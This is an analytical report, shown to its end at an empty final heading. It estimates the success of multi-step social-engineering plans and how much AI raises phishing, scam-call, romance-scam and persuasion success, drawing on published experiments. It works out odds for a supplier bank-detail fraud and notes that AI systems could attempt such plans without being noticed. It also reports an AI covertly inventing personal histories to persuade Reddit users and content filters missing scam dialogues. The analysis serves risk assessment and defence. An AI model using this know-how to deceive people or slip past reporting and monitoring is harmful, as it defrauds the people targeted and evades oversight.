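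People who fell for a message rarely reported it. Among employees who took a dangerous action and weren't then shown a training page, only 6% reported the email straight away. This supports treating success and reporting as separate outcomes. It also means that a plan is usually exposed by someone who refused, and that it may go unreported if it contacts only one person and that person complies.

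### Where the sums mislead

These formulas assume that one person's response has no effect on anyone else's. This assumption fails most obviously for delivery, because everyone at a company is behind the same filter. Suppose the filter blocks a message at half of all companies, and 20% of recipients click at the other half. The average click rate is 10%, which would give a 99.5% chance of at least one click among 50 people if responses were independent. The true chance at any one company is about 50%, and sending more copies there wouldn't raise it, because half the time the filter blocks them all.

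People also warn one another. *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Distler, 2023) used a webcam to observe 14 university employees at work as they received a fake message that appeared to come from a professor they worked with. Some who recognised it told their colleagues at once, and one phoned the professor. Seven reported it to the IT department. The four who clicked told nobody, and one of them felt that reporting it afterwards would make them look guilty. The sample is tiny, but it shows why warnings come from people who weren't fooled.

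With c and r both at 10%, a plan that needs one success from 50 people has a 99.5% chance of working if no one warns the others, but only a 50% chance if a single warning reaches everyone in time. Real offices are presumably somewhere in between. Warnings probably did little to lower the ETH Zurich click rates, because the emails arrived at random times and a colleague's warning would often have been about a different message.

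The discovery formula can also underestimate a plan's chances, because it treats contacts as if they happened one after another, when a sender can email 50 people at once. In F-Secure's tests, more than three times as many people fell for a message as reported it in the first five minutes, and reports overtook clicks only after about half an hour. Suppose each of 50 recipients has a 10% chance of clicking and, as in CISA's tests, 84% of clicks come within ten minutes. The chance of at least five clicks in those ten minutes is 41%, compared with the formula's 3% for five successes before a report. This matters only for plans whose steps can happen at the same time. If each step has to wait for the one before, defenders have hours or days to act on a report.

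The most serious problem with multiplying p by itself is that one success can make later ones easier. In the supplier frauds that the SEC investigated, purchasing staff in effect vouched for the false bank details by passing them on. If the first of five people has a 24.2% chance of complying, and each of the other four then has a 90% chance because the request comes from a colleague, the plan succeeds 16% of the time. Multiplying 24.2% by itself for all five gives only 0.08%. The estimate should therefore account for who each person will think the request comes from.

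A smaller version of the problem arises when the same person has to comply twice. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Two clicks in a row by the same person therefore happen about 2.5% of the time, rather than the 1.6% you would get by squaring the average click rate. Most of the difference seems to arise because some people are more likely to click than others. Hydari and colleagues estimate that the first click itself adds between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points to the chance of a second. Being caught doesn't reliably make people careful either. At the ETH Zurich company, employees in one half of the workforce were sent to a voluntary training page when they took a dangerous action. That half took 2,730 such actions, compared with 2,155 in the other half.

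Finally, a report of a phishing email may not lead to any action. *A Case Study of Phishing Incident Response in an Educational Organization* (Althobaiti, Jenkins and Vaniea, 2021) draws on observation of the help desk at a large British university and interviews with the teams it works with. The help desk normally passed a phishing email on to the technical teams only if several people had reported it. In one month it received reports of 21 campaigns that met this condition, and 40 reports of emails that nobody else had mentioned. Under the usual rule, the help desk would not have passed those 40 on. Large waves caused a different problem, because staff who received more than 100 identical reports would wait for them to slow down and then close them all together. Sometimes messages kept arriving even after technical teams had blocked the sender.

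The discovery formula can allow for this by replacing r with r × q, where q is the chance that a report leads to effective action. If q is one-third, close to the share of campaigns that the help desk would have passed on, the chance of five successes rises from 3% to 24%. For a message sent to only one person, q could be even lower, because there will never be a second report.

### Would anyone recognise the failure?

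A plan with many human steps should leave a trail of failed attempts. Someone would probably notice a suspicious email, but recognising it as part of a larger plan is much harder.

Defenders receive many reports, most of them about nothing important. At the ETH Zurich company, employees reported 7,191 real emails in 15 months. About half were harmless, and another third were spam or unwanted newsletters. Doing and colleagues (2024) worked with 50,000 emails that bank staff had reported over a similar period. One more report of a strange request would look like ordinary crime, and the right response is usually to delete the email and move on.

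Investigators can link similar attempts. The ETH Zurich researchers searched for emails similar to the reported ones and identified 252 large phishing campaigns in five months, containing 28,830 emails. A help-desk worker at the British university thought one reported message looked unusually believable, traced the sender and found that about a hundred people had received it. The discovery depended on the worker's curiosity, since a single report wouldn't normally have justified the effort. A later campaign varied its senders and subject lines so much that the university couldn't block it reliably and had to ask everyone to delete the messages.

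Money and physical addresses link separate attempts more reliably than wording does. The theft from the City of Portland failed because the receiving account had already appeared in another victim's report. A plan that needs bank accounts, rented rooms or hired helpers leaves more of these links than one that needs only clicks.

Assuming that the first report ends the plan is usually too strict when the targets are spread across many organisations, because a report at one rarely protects the others. The assumption is more accurate when all the contacts are at one small company, where the same few people see everything.

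For the same reason, the lack of known failures is weak evidence that AI systems haven't been attempting plans of this kind. The recipient of a deceptive email can't tell from the message whether a person or an AI wrote it, or what the sender meant to do next. The company running the AI could learn more by checking its own records.

### The supplier's bank account, with numbers

The opening example, a fraudulent change of bank details, shows how the method works on a whole plan. The fraud needs a clerk, a manager and the accounts staff at one company to cooperate. Most of the inputs are assumptions, because nobody has published success rates for these steps.

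| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The email gets past the filter and reaches the clerk | 50% | Assumed |
| The clerk takes it up and believes it | 24.2% | Borrowed from the click rate for messages personalised by a person (Czybik and colleagues) |
| The request survives the call-back rule | 10% | Assumed: staff skip or mishandle the call one time in ten |
| The manager approves | 90% | Assumed: the clerk has already vouched for the change |
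| The company pays an invoice before anyone notices | 80% | Assumed |

The borrowed rate covers both attention and compliance, so attention has no separate row. The rate could be too high, because accepting new bank details is a bigger step than clicking a link, or too low, because handling such requests is part of the clerk's job.

Multiplying the five values gives 0.9%, or about one success in 115 attempts. Values less favorable to the attacker (20%, 10%, 2%, 70% and 50%) give 0.014%, and more favorable ones (90%, 40%, 30%, 95% and 90%) give 9%. All of these values seem defensible, so the odds for a single company are somewhere between one in 7,000 and one in 11. The call-back rule contributes more to that range than any other factor.

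If the plan can target any of 200 companies and needs only one success, the central estimate implies an 83% chance that it works. The pessimistic inputs give 3%, and the optimistic ones make success almost certain. This range is too wide to show whether such a campaign would work.

An attacker who needs one particular company might keep trying, so the discovery formula applies. Each attempt succeeds with chance c = 0.9%. An attempt can be discovered in two main ways. The clerk may recognise the email and report it. This happens in 11% of attempts if the clerk reports 22% of the messages that arrive, the rate Lain and colleagues found among office workers who used computers frequently. Or the clerk may believe the email, call the real supplier and learn that the request is false, which happens in another 11% of attempts. The total chance of discovery per attempt is therefore r = 22%. Even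 with unlimited attempts, the chance of success before the first discovery is about 4%.

Without the call-back rule, the chance rises to 9% for a single attempt and 44% for an attacker who keeps trying. The call stops most of the requests that the clerk believes and alerts the company each time it does.

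## How much AI raises the success of phishing, scam calls and long scams

How much AI raises an attacker's success depends on what it replaces, and the experiments on email, phone calls and long scams make different comparisons. The estimate for the fraudulent bank change used a click rate of 24.2%, from emails that a person had tailored to each recipient. AI-tailored emails in the same experiment had a click rate of 10.0%, which would cut the estimated chance of success from 0.9% to about 0.4%. But an attacker who had been sending everyone the same message, with a click rate of 3.9%, would do better by switching to AI.

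### Tailored emails at a German university

Czybik and colleagues, who presented their experiment at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026, started with 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig. Web searches for their email addresses found public information about roughly half of them. For most of that half, AI models summarised the search results into a profile and wrote an email to suit it. A senior security researcher did the same by hand for 100 randomly chosen people, spending five minutes researching each person and two writing the email. The remaining employees received a generic message, either a password-reset notice based on the university's earlier tests or an AI-written survey invitation.

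| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The rate for AI-tailored emails is 10.4% here, not 10.0%, because the table counts every rate per delivered email.

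AI made no clear difference to the generic messages, so any gain came from tailoring. Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the effect when they say that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, because tailored emails could go only to people with public information, whereas most of the generic emails went to people without any. As a check, the researchers also sent generic messages to 600 randomly chosen people with public information, who clicked on about 6% of the messages, compared with 3% to 4% for people without it.

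Among similar people, AI tailoring raised the click rate from about 6% to 10.4%, an increase of 4.5 percentage points or a ratio of 1.8. The comparison group had only about 35 clicks, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.5. Some of the increase may also come from the subject of the emails, because the tailored ones were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations, which may interest university staff more than a survey does. At UC San Diego Health, changing the message moved the click rate from under 2% to over 30% without any tailoring.

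The comparison between AI and the human writer is cleaner, because both used the same invented senders and similar topics. The human's emails got more than twice as many clicks per delivery as the AI's, and the 95% confidence interval for the human's rate, 17% to 34%, excludes the AI's rate. However, one person wrote all 100 emails, and another expert might have done much better or worse.

The AI in this experiment was also far less capable than the best models of late 2026. The researchers used small open models, mostly with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which ran on a single graphics card. One sign of this weakness is that the AI's emails did worst with the people it had the most information about. The click rate was 12.7% for people with the shortest profiles and 6.3% for people with the longest, hardly more than the generic messages got from that group. Emails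 based on long profiles tended to drift away from the facts about the recipient. In a small separate trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles.

Czybik and colleagues treat the human rate as an upper bound on what better models could achieve. That seems wrong, since it's possible to do better than a person who has seven minutes per email.

The university told staff a week beforehand that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates. The exemption from the spam filter may have raised them, but probably not by much, because the filter flagged only one email when the researchers tested it on 3,949 of them. Once a campaign is under way, though, defenders can block it by filtering out the sender names it reuses.

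### Volunteers who clicked half the time

A better-known experiment, described in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, produced much higher rates. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants stated their affiliation and field, and were told on the sign-up form to expect targeted marketing emails. Ordinary spam emails got clicks from 12% of recipients, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for AI-written emails, and 56% for AI-written emails that a person had checked and sometimes corrected.

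The equal rates for AI and human experts are weak evidence that the two are equally good. Only 26 people received the AI's emails and 24 the experts', with 14 and 13 clicks, so the true difference could be as much as 28 points in either direction. The experts also wrote a single invitation to a research project, broad enough to suit most of the group, while the AI worked from a detailed profile of each recipient. And a formatting error affected the links in 11 of the 24 expert emails, which oddly got a click rate of 72%, compared with about 38% for the other 13. That gap may be due to chance, but without the error the AI might have had a higher click rate than the experts.

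The setting probably explains much of why more than half of these people clicked, when only a tenth of the Braunschweig staff did. The volunteers had agreed to receive emails related to their interests, whereas the university had warned its staff about phishing. The volunteers had also supplied information that helped the AI find the right person online, and it built an accurate and useful profile in 88% of cases.

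The other groups give a rough idea of how much the setting mattered. The spam text and the experts' email each got about twice the click rate of their nearest equivalents in Braunschweig. If the setting caused that doubling, the same effect would raise the AI's 10.4% to a little over 20%. Better models and better information would have to explain the rest of the increase to 54%. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best models of 2024. This calculation is crude because the messages also differed, but it suggests that both explanations matter.

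The Braunschweig rates are the better starting point for estimating how often an attack on employees succeeds. The volunteer experiment is more useful as a sign that stronger models can close much of the gap with a skilled person.

Microsoft has published the same two figures, 54% for AI-automated phishing and 12% for ordinary attempts. A separate test would be unlikely to match both, so Microsoft was almost certainly quoting this experiment, and its figures shouldn't count as independent evidence.

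AI can also help defenders. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious emails were, it flagged all 51 of the AI-written emails from the experiment and none of 18 legitimate ones. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the same 51. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that a filter rarely flags real mail by mistake. A filter that wrongly flagged 10% of real mail would be unusable in most offices, but it would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

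### More detail helps if it is right

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied how the amount of personal detail in phishing emails affects people's responses. They asked 180 US workers for their employer, job title, duties, a coworker's name and a project they shared with that coworker. GPT-4o used varying amounts of this information to write eight phishing emails for each worker. For each email, the worker chose whether to open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Participants knew that all the emails were simulated phishing.

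Participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when the email used only their employer's name and 43.0% of the time when it used all the details, a ratio of about 1.35. These are stated intentions, so neither rate estimates real clicks. The ratio may carry over better to real clicks, and it is modest given that an outsider would often struggle to learn about a shared project.

Wrong details could make an email less convincing. A third of the 329 comments about how well an email fitted the participant's work were negative. One participant noticed that an email mentioned lesson plans, which weren't part of the job. This may help explain the poor results for long profiles in Braunschweig, since an AI given more facts has more chances to get one wrong.

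Tailoring also seemed to reduce reporting. Among participants who chose not to open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28%, while more chose to delete it. Stated clicks per stated report rose from about 1.3 to 2.7. The discovery formula depends on this ratio, so tailoring could help a plan with several human steps more than the rise in clicks alone suggests. The effect might be larger or smaller in a real office, where reporting takes more effort than ticking a box.

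### AI on the phone

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Sounds Vishy*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, speech recognition and a synthetic voice to build a system that could hold a phone conversation without human help. The researchers hired 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company, without telling them that AI would make the calls. Each participant took three calls. Two callers asked for harmless information, and the third asked for the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or social security number, all fictitious.

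Overall, 52% of participants gave the third caller what it wanted. The rate depended heavily on what the researchers had told them beforehand:

| Instructions to the participant | Gave the information |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 77% |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 58% |
| The same, with examples of what to protect | 38% |
| The same, with a video saying that phone scammers had targeted the company | 33% |

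Strong warnings cut the compliance rate by more than half, whereas phishing training at UC San Diego Health cut clicks by less than two percentage points. Timing may explain the difference, since these participants heard the warning just before the phone rang, while employees may have taken a course months before a phishing email arrives.

Of the 116 people who didn't give up the information, 61 refused outright and 48 put the caller off, for example by offering a transfer or asking for an email. The system then hung up. A persistent attacker could have followed up, although a transfer would have involved a colleague who might be suspicious.

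The 52% compliance rate covers only people who answered, because the researchers excluded anyone who let the calls go to an answering machine. It isn't comparable with the 3.7% of all phones called in the Arizona State experiment, where most calls reached voicemail. Participants also had nothing to lose by giving away an invented password, and some may have thought that being helpful was part of the role. None of the 240 dealt with a human caller, so the result shows that AI can get people to comply but not whether it does so more often than a human would.

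After learning the truth, 82% of participants said they had suspected an AI immediately or after a few exchanges. Hindsight probably inflates that figure. If it is accurate, at least a third of participants suspected an AI and still gave away the information. Perhaps a caller doesn't need to sound human to succeed, or perhaps people in a role-play had no reason to care.

A larger study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), used more voices but no live conversation. It gave recordings or transcripts of scam calls to a total of 4,100 US adults. Across five types of scam, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The highest rate was 36%, for a call supposedly from a relative in distress. The best AI voices scored about as well as human ones and sometimes slightly better.

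The 16.5% figure could be too high or too low for a real call. It includes people who "might" comply, which raises it, but a recording can't respond to doubts as a live caller can, which may lower it. The researchers conclude that the main risk at present is cheap automation, not exceptional persuasiveness, though they don't rule out that future systems could be exceptionally persuasive.

### How romance-baiting scams divide the work

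Long scams seem better suited to AI because most of the work is conversation. In romance baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most had done low-level work in Southeast Asian scam compounds, many as victims of trafficking.

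Junior workers send many opening messages and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They chat with the rest every day, using scripts and an invented persona. Once a target trusts them, they hand the conversation to senior staff, who introduce the investment. The victim usually sees small gains at first and can often withdraw some money, which makes larger deposits feel safe. When the victim tries to withdraw more, the scammers invent fees or technical problems.

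In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on making first contact and building trust. The other 13% handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technology.

AI was already part of the daily work. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards mentioned ChatGPT, which workers used to translate, polish or draft messages. None described an operation that had fully automated the trust-building. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than automated access to a model. They also said senior specialists handled the final stage themselves, since a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

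The early screening of targets fits Herley's model. If cheap AI conversation let scammers screen less strictly, senior staff would have to handle more targets, who would probably be less promising, so the last stage could become the bottleneck.

### A week of chatting with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could build trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted by text with two partners, one a person and the other an AI that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers believed both were human. Both partners followed plans that drew on scammers' manuals but kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human persuaded four (18%). Volunteers also rated the AI higher for trust.

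With so few people, the difference in compliance is only borderline significant. The p-value is about 0.03 if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and 0.18 if nobody installed both. The human also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have wanted one app more than the other.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so they had much less practice than a working scammer. They may also have been less attentive than the AI. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and several praised it as a good listener. An attacker wouldn't care whether the AI succeeded through skill or constant attention, but a more attentive human might have closed some of the gap.

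The 46% is best read as the share of people already in a week-long conversation who will do a small favour. The volunteers had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. Real targets can ignore a stranger's first message or stop replying on the second day, and the experiment did not measure how many would. Installing a free app also doesn't show that someone would hand over their savings.

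AI companies may have trouble detecting romance-baiting conversations with their usual filters. The researchers generated 250 week-long dialogues of this kind and tested three commercial content filters on them. The filters identified none of the scams and flagged only harmless remarks. Each message looks friendly on its own, so detection would probably require examining whole conversations.

### Success per contact

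The table puts the comparisons side by side. It leaves out the voice experiments because neither provides a comparable rate for live human callers.

| What AI replaced | Action | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generic email to similar people | Click | About 6% | 10.4% | 1.8 | Czybik and colleagues |
| A spam text | Click | 12% | 54% | 4.7 | Heiding and colleagues |
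| An email tailored by a person | Click | 24.2% | 10.4% | 0.4 | Czybik and colleagues |
| An experts' email, the same for everyone | Click | 54% | 54% | 1.0 | Heiding and colleagues |
| A trained human chat partner | Install an app | 18% | 46% | 2.5 | Gressel and colleagues |

A reasonable central estimate is that AI doubles the click rate for an attacker who currently sends generic emails to employees. A fourfold or fivefold increase seems possible with a strong model and receptive recipients. If a skilled person already tailors each email, a sensible default is that AI doesn't change the click rate. This is a higher estimate than the Braunschweig result suggests, but the models there were small.

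Newer models may not raise these estimates much through better writing alone. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of their AI-written emails in 2024 needed no changes, up from 25% a year earlier. Yet correcting the remaining faults by hand raised the click rate only from 54% to 56%, a difference well within chance. Larger gains would more likely come from better information about the recipient, or from a conversation after the first message, which is closer to what the debate and donation experiments measure.

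None of the email experiments measured what people did after clicking, so applying the same ratios to passwords or payments is a guess. The ratio of 2.5 for long conversations is the least certain. A ratio anywhere from 1 to 2.5 for the trust-building stage would fit the evidence, as would no increase for the final stage while humans still run it.

### Cost per contact

AI has a larger and more certain effect on the cost of tailored email than on its success rate. In Braunschweig, AI produced 4,010 emails for about $120, or 3 cents each. A researcher took seven minutes per email, which costs about $4 at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour. The researcher's emails had a higher click rate, but the cost per click still works out at about $17, compared with 30 cents with AI.

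AI saves much less money where wages are low. At the global average wage, which Heiding and colleagues put at $2.25 an hour, getting a click by hand would cost about $1.10. That would be about four times the cost with AI, instead of nearly 60 times.

Their claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable needs similar care. No good data exist on how many clicks lead to money, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate marketing, with a middle value of 2.35%, and assumed a gain of $136 per victim. They also used the volunteers' click rate of 54%. On those assumptions, someone in the US who runs a fully automated campaign earns about $66 an hour more than in an ordinary job. With Braunschweig's 10.4% in place of the 54%, that person would earn about $18 an hour less than in an ordinary job. Someone who would otherwise earn the global average wage would still make about $15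 an hour more from phishing.

That excludes the cost of building the system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate at $16,120. At the global average wage, the campaign would recover that cost after about 10,000 emails at the volunteers' click rate, or about 66,000 at the Braunschweig rate.

Automated phone calls were less cost-effective. Figueiredo and colleagues' scam calls lasted just under two minutes and cost 38.5 cents each, mostly for the synthetic voice. Each success cost $0.50 to $1.16, depending on how strongly the researchers had warned the participants. A human caller earning $2.25 an hour would cost about 7 cents for the same talking time, not counting time spent waiting for someone to answer. Heiding and colleagues' voice study found that human callers would lose money at US wages, while several AI voices would make a profit. The expected profit was only $1 to $3 an hour, so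 it would take months of continuous calling to recover the cost of building the system.

These prices are part of the reason scam compounds still use people. Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices, along with police raids on the compounds, to push the gangs towards automation.

An attacker who has $1,000 and doesn't need any particular target could get about 3,500 clicks from AI-tailored emails at the Braunschweig rates, or about 60 from emails written by a person on the average US wage. But if the plan needs one particular clerk, saving $4 on an email matters much less than whether AI or a person is more likely to succeed with that clerk.

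## What persuasion experiments show about conversation with AI

Whether AI would succeed with a particular clerk depends partly on how the clerk responds once a conversation has begun. Several large experiments measure how much AI persuades people who are already talking to it. They provide evidence about compliance in the formula for a single human step, but not about delivery or attention.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

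*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

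| Human persuaders | Background | Shift in agreement, relative to control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | No preparation | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
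| The same debaters after coaching | Eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The first four leads come from all three experiments combined, and the last comes from the experiment with coached debaters. Measured the second way, AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points. Coaching improved the debaters' results by about 1 point, which could be chance.

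The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Yet none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

These leads are points on a scale of agreement, so a lead of 4.6 doesn't mean that AI won over an extra 4.6% of people. Among those who opposed the policy at the start, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. But they probably didn't hold their initial views strongly. In the election experiments in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, conversations with AI raised support for a candidate by only 2 or 3 points out of 100.

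### Speed and volume

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half on each, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

An AI writing at human speed still tied with some of the best debaters in the world, and an operator could run thousands of copies of it at once.

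Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains most of the advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. This is a correlation between group averages, and the restriction changed speed, length and number of claims at once, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

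*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that try to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, supports part of this explanation. The AI was much less effective when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. When they asked it to keep its replies short, it used half as many words and made about a third fewer claims, but was not clearly less effective. Facts seem to matter, but beyond some number, more of them may add little.

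Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the experiments with debaters, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an earlier study of 19 models in which personalisation made little difference. This seems to conflict with the phishing experiment at TU Braunschweig, where AI tailoring nearly doubled the click rate among similar people. The likely reason for the difference is that tailoring makes a phishing email look genuine, and someone who has signed up for a chat isn't wondering whether it is genuine.

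The advantage in volume should shrink on the phone. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and few people would let a stranger talk for that long. Speech would also help the human persuaders, who typed only about 34 words a minute. The researchers had kept them from copying and pasting, and from typing while they waited for a reply, whereas a working scammer can paste from a script. None of these experiments used voice, so how much of the lead would remain is a guess.

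AI's lead seems to be small in very short messages, which have little room for facts. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared charity appeals of up to 280 characters written by GPT-4.5 and by people. Readers could donate part of a 10-cent bonus. The AI's appeals raised more in both experiments, but the differences were small and none of the human writers were specialist fundraisers.

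### Where the extra donations came from

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each tried to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The widely repeated finding that AI was more than three times as effective comes from this comparison.

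The "three times" compares increases over the control group, not total donations. If people gave 40 pence after a neutral chat, they would have given about 47 pence after talking to a canvasser and 61 pence after talking to the AI, which is 1.3 times the canvasser figure. The threefold ratio is also imprecise, because the canvassers' increase could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the AI's lead of 14.7 pence stayed the same, the ratio would be between about 2 and 11.

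The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, which is the more important result for a plan that needs people to agree. Among those who gave, the average gift was 12.9 pence higher with the AI.

Six extra givers per 100 people, each giving at most £1, can add no more than 6 pence to the average donation, so at least 8.7 of the 14.7 pence came from larger gifts. That requires at least two-thirds of the people who talked to a canvasser to have given something. These limits are approximate because the published figures are statistically adjusted. In the example with 40 pence, the numbers fit if 81% of the people who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 57 pence, and 87% of those who talked to the AI gave an average of 70 pence.

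On the yes-or-no question, AI's success rate was at most about 1.1 times that of an experienced human. This ratio may understate what AI could do with a harder request. The request here cost pennies and nearly everyone approved of it, and when most people already say yes, there is little room to improve. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) similarly argues that decisions about fractions of a pound may reveal little about real donation decisions.

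The effect of a single conversation also fades. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This fading matters little to someone who needs a password the same day, but much more to someone who needs a helper to cooperate for months, though an AI could keep talking to that helper.

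### Changing minds and changing actions

Signing a petition is a better example of a yes-or-no step. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models talk to UK adults for about seven minutes about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons and pig welfare. They counted only people who completed the signing process, which required entering their name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive updates.

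Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second, compared with a neutral chat. Both figures measure the effect of an AI asking compared with nobody asking. No human persuader took part, so they are not uplifts in the sense used for phishing.

Part of the improvement between the studies came from instructions that aimed to get people to act instead of changing their opinions. But the instruction to argue with facts about the issue, which both studies used, also did better in the second study (about 16 points, up from 12). Newer models or a somewhat different set of petitions could explain that increase.

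The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few combinations, a moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed, since the 95% confidence interval for the first study runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5.

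The results for factual argument are more convincing. Factual argument was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for the best strategy, which let the AI choose among all the others. So the large volume of facts that gives AI its lead over debaters may matter less when the goal is to get someone to act.

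Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. An AI doesn't need to change a sympathetic person's mind to get them to do something they hadn't got round to.

Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck is getting people to engage, since the choice of strategy made fairly little difference to whether people signed. The best strategy beat the worst by 7.5 points, which isn't trivial but is small compared with the effect of having the conversation at all.

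### One open conversation or eight weeks of hints

People chose to join these conversations and knew they were in a study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had a normal chatbot, and a third had a normal chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

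The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

The open and covert tests differed in more than secrecy, so the 21-fold difference in their effects can't be attributed to secrecy alone. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, and most people probably don't bring up economic policy with a chatbot very often. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect presumably had less time to fade. The experiment mainly shows how much the effect depends on getting someone to spend several minutes on the subject, and the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

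### Attention has to come from somewhere

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion relies on "enforced exposure", in which participants are made to see the message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) instead treats persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. According to Simon, the paper estimates that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This saving of a quarter to a half is far smaller than the saving on writing a tailored email.

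*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections which reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted answered its AI chatbot. If the voters who answered had reacted like the paid participants in the petition studies, the chatbot would have produced two or three extra signatures per 1,000 people contacted, compared with 128 to 197 per 1,000 in the studies.

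Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers in Zurich let an AI post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view. The AI's accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, partly by inventing personal histories such as having been raped. These readers gave their attention without being paid, though they had asked for counterarguments.

A workplace target falls somewhere between the voter and the Reddit user. An accounts clerk is paid to answer suppliers, so they are much more likely to reply than a voter who gets a campaign text. But the job also gives the clerk a reason to deal with the request quickly rather than spend 14 minutes hearing arguments for it.

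### Costly, suspicious and forbidden requests

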